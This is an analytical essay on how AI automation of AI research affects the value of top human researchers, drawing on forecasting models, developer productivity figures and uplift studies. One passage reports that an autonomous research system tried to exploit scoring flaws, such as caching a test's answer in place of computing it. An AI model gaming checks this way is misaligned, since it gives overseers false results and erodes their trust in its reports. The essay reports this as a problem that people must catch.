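A sceptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these get larger as models do. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt that large experiments are indispensable, though progress might have been faster with more of them.

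Better judgement could matter a great deal even with the same compute. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if everyone there were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, another set of interviews by Forethought, researchers thought abundant AI labour might speed up progress between 2 and 20 times. They expected it to help by designing better experiments, catching subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early. Experienced researchers do these things now, so AI would compete directly with their most valuable skill.

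The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives taste an even larger role. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with AI taking over coding. Faster coding then helps less and less because experiments wait for compute, and further acceleration depends mainly on taste. In the model, all human researchers become obsolete once AI matches the best human researcher's taste. In a mid-2026 update, one of the group's forecasters estimated that top researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as median ones.

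If this model is right, human taste is most valuable after AI takes over coding and before it matches the best researchers' taste. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dates the start of that period to when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the median date at mid-2028. In December 2025, his colleague Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that AI would go from that point to far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything within three years. Researchers would lose their advantage before AI reached that level, so their value could peak only briefly.

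After that, AI's taste might improve fast enough to keep accelerating progress without more compute or better coding. This happened in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. In the median case, taste alone was not enough, and each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last.

### Would an early talent advantage last?

In the most optimistic view for a company with the best researchers, they build the best AI research system, which then helps the company build an even better one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way (quoted in Whitfill and Wu). Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country.

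Faster research doesn't automatically lengthen a lead measured in months. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when it completes a system that makes its research four times faster. Six months later, when its rival builds a similar system, the leader has done 24 months' worth of research at the old pace. The rival can now repeat that work in six months, so the lead is still six months. But the gap in capability is four times as large, and the leader may be able to turn it into more revenue, chips or researchers. In the earlier model of a leaking lead, this would strengthen the feedback by which having a lead helps extend it.

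The compounding could also stall. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to its own improvement is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger. They also expect "growth spurts" when AI is good at only some kinds of research. If a training run has two stages and AI makes one almost free, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the other, and the company again depends on the people who can improve that stage.

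The leader's advantage may instead fade as rivals get similar systems. They might build their own, learn the methods from people who change jobs, or rent the leader's model. Kokotajlo expects any one company's lead to be smaller than in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote in which a single developer pulls ahead.

If every company has similar automated researchers, the advantage may go to whoever owns the most compute. Suppose company A's researchers get four units of progress from each unit of compute, while company B's get only two. A has one unit of compute and B has three, so they make four and six units of progress. Then both get an AI system that chooses experiments better than any of their staff and gets five units of progress from each unit of compute. A now makes five units and B makes fifteen. A's better researchers had let it make two-thirds as much progress as B with a third of the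 compute, but once both companies use the same AI system, A makes only a third as much.

Compute would matter even if labour could easily replace experiments, because AI workers run on chips too. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, the amount of AI labour a company could get from its chips was a bigger limit on self-sustaining acceleration than the tasks AI couldn't do. His model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it probably understates how much chips matter.

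This is bad news for small companies with famous founders. Fortune (2026), writing about the departures from Thinking Machines, noted that the largest developers buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, while newer labs may struggle to get what they need. A small company with a famous founder can do well while taste is scarce, but it has to secure its compute before AI makes taste widely available.

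### A model you lose when you leave

A strong unreleased model could also help a company keep its researchers. Suppose a researcher gets three times as much done with her employer's private model as she would without AI, but only twice as much with the best model available outside. If she leaves, her output falls by a third. A rival should therefore offer her less than it would if everyone had the same tools, and her employer may be able to keep her for less.

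Unlike unvested shares, a private model costs the company nothing extra per researcher it keeps. It would discourage researchers from leaving to found startups as well as to join competitors, because a new startup can only use models that others release or rent out. Researchers may also want to stay to see what comes next. According to The State of AI, when OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic, he said the next few years at the frontier would be especially formative. That suggests he wanted to work at a frontier developer, but it doesn't suggest that private models were the reason.

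Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it has limits. It disappears when the company releases the model or a competitor builds one as good. It reverses for a company that has fallen behind, because its researchers would get better tools by leaving. And if the model becomes good enough to replace a researcher, her employer has much less reason to keep her.

### What each view predicts

The three views of what happens to a talent advantage make different predictions, although more than one could be right at different times.

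| View | Pay | Job moves | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early advantage compounds | Rises steeply for the few people who can still improve the best systems | Researchers gather at the leader and rarely leave | The gap in capability widens, even if the lead in months doesn't |
| Rivals catch up with similar systems | The premium for stars shrinks as AI matches their taste | Companies lose less when a star leaves, so they bid less | Leads shorten, whoever employs the best people |
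| Compute owners win | A few stars may earn more for a while, but spending shifts to chips | Researchers leave small labs for companies with more compute | Rankings increasingly follow compute |

High pay for stars wouldn't be enough to determine which view is right, because it is consistent with all three as long as people have better taste than AI. Individual job moves are also ambiguous. Lilian Weng's move from Thinking Machines to OpenAI, which has far more compute, fits both the compounding view and the compute view. But according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), she said she was leaving because being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job.

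A better test would be to compare developers with similar amounts of compute once they all have capable AI research systems. If those with the strongest researchers keep pulling ahead, talent still matters. If their results converge, a company that paid $100 million for a researcher's judgement will have bought an advantage its rivals can now get from a model.

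## What do 2025 and 2026 show about the need for human researchers?

AI now does much of the coding at the largest developers and runs a growing share of their experiments, but people still decide what to work on. When compute is scarce, this makes good judgement more valuable, until AI's judgement matches that of the best researchers. The evidence that AI's judgement is catching up is weaker than the evidence that AI does much of the coding.

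### What the developers report

The Anthropic figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the OpenAI figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Alphabet reported the Google figure.

| Developer | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Lines added to its production code that it can trace to its Claude models |
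| Anthropic | 8 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Lines merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | About 4 times as much output per person | Median estimate in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026 | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days |
| Google | 50% of new code in 2026 | The whole company's code, including work unrelated to AI research |

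Anthropic's 80% is a cautious count. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer is weaker evidence about research, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time coding, and the other work on each project still takes as long as it did. Even if coding took no time, she could finish only twice as many projects, and would write only twice as much code. Writing eight times as much suggests that AI sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code matters less. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that researchers' output has plausibly more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagree.

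OpenAI's figure counts the time agents run, so a researcher who leaves four agents running all day adds four agent-workdays even if three of them fail. Its spending figures are more informative. At customer prices, the median researcher uses over $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth use over $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively, so the AI bill for the heaviest users already exceeds Anthropic's average wage cost of about $1.2 million.

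In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, which automates research by repeatedly rewriting and testing programs, had shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. In the earlier example, an improvement of that size justified paying a researcher $100 million a year.

### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

In autumn 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had judged this by its own metrics.

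OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is believable, but the system often needs help. In OpenAI's data from the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this is consistent with OpenAI's claim, and "intern" is an accurate term.

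OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. But planning would be a small fraction of the output even if agents did all of it, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines.

The share of decisions people make is a better measure of how much they are needed. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding* (Miller, 2026) reports that users made roughly 70% of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80% of the execution. Most of those users were not frontier researchers, but Anthropic describes a similar division of work among its own staff and says Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

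### How much faster does research go?

METR has tried several ways of measuring this. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, early 2025 | Developers with and without AI | 19% slower with AI (2% to 39% slower) |
| Experiment, late 2025, some of the same developers | Developers with and without AI | 18% faster (38% faster to 9% slower) |
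| Experiment, late 2025, new developers | Developers with and without AI | 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower) |
| Survey, early 2026 | Workers' own estimates with and without AI | Work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and 3 times as fast |
| Assessment of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Its progress since October 2025 and before | 1.9 times the earlier pace (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | People using a newer or an older Claude model | 1.8 times as fast with the newer one |

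The late-2025 experiment probably understates the gain from AI. METR (2026) asked developers to list tasks from their own projects, then chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Others refused to take part, though this may be partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

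Surveys err in the other direction, by overstating how much AI helps. In the first experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. When METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, its own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

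The gap between speed and value in the survey matters for research because AI can save a researcher a lot of time on work she may not have needed, such as a handsome dashboard built in ten minutes. Anthropic's fourfold estimate has a similar weakness, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI helped as much as if every employee had done four hours' work in each hour.

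METR's November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of choosing tasks by giving everyone the same one. People spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the difference between the two models on one task, not the total effect of AI.

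### Inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most relevant study because it covers a frontier developer's actual progress. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

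Taken literally, those numbers imply that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI, and that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. This is much less than the eightfold rise in code. If AI had sped up coding eightfold and nothing else, an overall speedup of 1.6 times would mean that coding used to be about 43% of the work. The other 57% would now take up about 91% of the time. Anthropic has already run into one bottleneck in that other work, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

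METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is the kind of know-how a departing researcher takes with her.

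Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026), while a private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Some outside experts had expected far less, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

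METR's most important finding on whether people are still needed is that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In September, METR (2026) had also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, despite a substantial improvement on tasks whose results are easy to verify. The assessment covers an early version of that model.

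### Experiments without a researcher

Several groups have let AI run the whole cycle of research on a narrow problem. One is Recursive Superintelligence, a startup founded in late 2025 (unrelated to Ricursive Intelligence). Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and keeps the changes that help. The company's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published in June 2026, reported records on three benchmarks. One involved training a small language model as well as possible on a fixed budget, and another involved training one as fast as possible.

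The third benchmark tested 235 kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations. The score is 0.5 for matching a standard version and 1 for reaching the limit of the hardware. Recursive's system raised the best public score from 0.699 to 0.754. That reduced the remaining distance to the limit by 18%, which doesn't mean that the kernels ran 18% faster. BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* adds that writing kernels is a highly specialised skill, and that the system produced these ideas without deep expertise in it. Kernel specialists may become less scarce before generalists with good judgement do.

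The system also tried to exploit flaws in the scoring on all three benchmarks, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. For instance, a program might save the answer to a test and return it instead of repeating the calculation. Someone has to notice when a result is too good to be true, which is much easier when the test has a known limit than when nobody knows what the right answer looks like.

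*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a more open problem that Anthropic gave its agents. They had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance, treated as the floor, and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, treated as the ceiling. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They worked roughly ten times as many hours as the two people, but at $22 an hour Anthropic could easily afford them. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

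Other experiments show where such agents get stuck. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that tests a model's ideas by running them. It found a way to train a small model in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, but the models' ideas tended to stop improving early. Developers pay star researchers for their best ideas, and rewarding a model for successful ideas improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on simple ideas.

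Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models to find a better training algorithm for a small language model, some lasting eight days. Knowing when to give up on an approach is a large part of research taste. Prime Intellect observed that Anthropic's Opus kept stopping, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same settings.

### Can AI choose the next experiment?

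Anthropic compared its models' judgement with its researchers' at 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 56% to 72%.

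Anthropic had deliberately picked the researchers' mistakes. It also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there they won only about 20% of the time. If *q* is the share of a researcher's decisions that are mistakes, a model with these two success rates wins overall when

0.64 × *q* + 0.20 × (1 − *q*) > 0.5,

which requires *q* to be above 68%. Few of the people in Luan's group of 150 can be wrong that often. A model that usually loses is still useful to someone who can tell when it is right, but telling takes taste too.

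In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Opus 5.5 designed experiments about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt, a result much more favourable to AI. The results can both be right, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and worked on small problems with quick feedback, while Anthropic's researchers faced problems like a training run that kept crashing. Neither test involved choosing a research direction that would prove useful only a year later.

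Anthropic suggests that such choices may matter less than people think. Breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a system with mediocre taste could compensate by running many experiments. That works best when experiments are cheap, since a developer that can afford only a few giant runs still has to choose them well.

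Models also continue to fall short on less tidy work. Epoch AI gave six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### A comparison with mathematics

Mathematics suits AI better than most research because a computer can check whether a proof is right, but people still helped steer some of the best results. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, Radar Digital reported that month.

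In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did a huge amount of work in a direction set by people. OpenAI's account would mean that its agents needed much less from people than Pagano's did.

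### Why do developers still compete for researchers?

Developers kept hiring senior researchers while AI wrote more and more of their code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI recruited Noam Shazeer and Lilian Weng, Anthropic recruited John Jumper, and Meta recruited Luke Metz. The simplest explanation is that human judgement is still scarce, which agrees with METR's findings and with Anthropic's test of next steps. But some of this demand may be temporary, because Weng's job is to lead research on AI that improves itself, and if she succeeds, OpenAI may need fewer people like her.

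A company might also hire a researcher to keep her from a rival. This is only partly a separate explanation, because it makes sense only if the rival needs her. But such a hire doesn't necessarily show that her research taste is needed. The rival may want her for what she knows about her employer's methods, which can be valuable even if AI has better taste than she does.

Reputation may have been one reason Anthropic hired Jumper, a Nobel laureate, between filing to go public and listing its shares. A laureate appeals to investors, as do impressive figures about automation, and Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published its unaudited figures within days of the filing. But Meta, which has been listed since 2012, also kept recruiting, so an approaching share sale can't explain all the hiring.

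Companies that did well by hiring stars in 2023 may also have carried on out of habit. Habit is hard to tell from prudence, since nobody knows when AI will match the best researchers' judgement, and a company with a $10 billion compute budget loses little by keeping people it turns out not to need. The hires alone aren't enough to separate these explanations, but it would help to know how much compute the new recruits control and how often they overrule the agents' suggestions.

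Junior hiring should react sooner, because agents now do the well-defined tasks that companies used to give to beginners. In the wider technology industry, SignalFire's 2025 report found that new graduates made up only 7% of hires at the largest companies, and that graduate hiring had fallen by more than half since 2019. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers did better. But much of this decline came before coding agents could do a beginner's job, and higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also contributed.

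Frontier developers, by contrast, are still recruiting. In 2025 Anthropic hired far more researchers and engineers than it lost, even as Claude took over the coding, and Chinese developers compete hard for the best new graduates. These companies seem to be hiring a few beginners who might become senior researchers, and using agents for the work that a larger group of beginners used to do.

Relying on AI agents for help could make it harder for beginners to learn. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team ended its office hours. Researchers get answers faster this way, but a newcomer who takes every problem to an agent spends less time learning from experienced colleagues.
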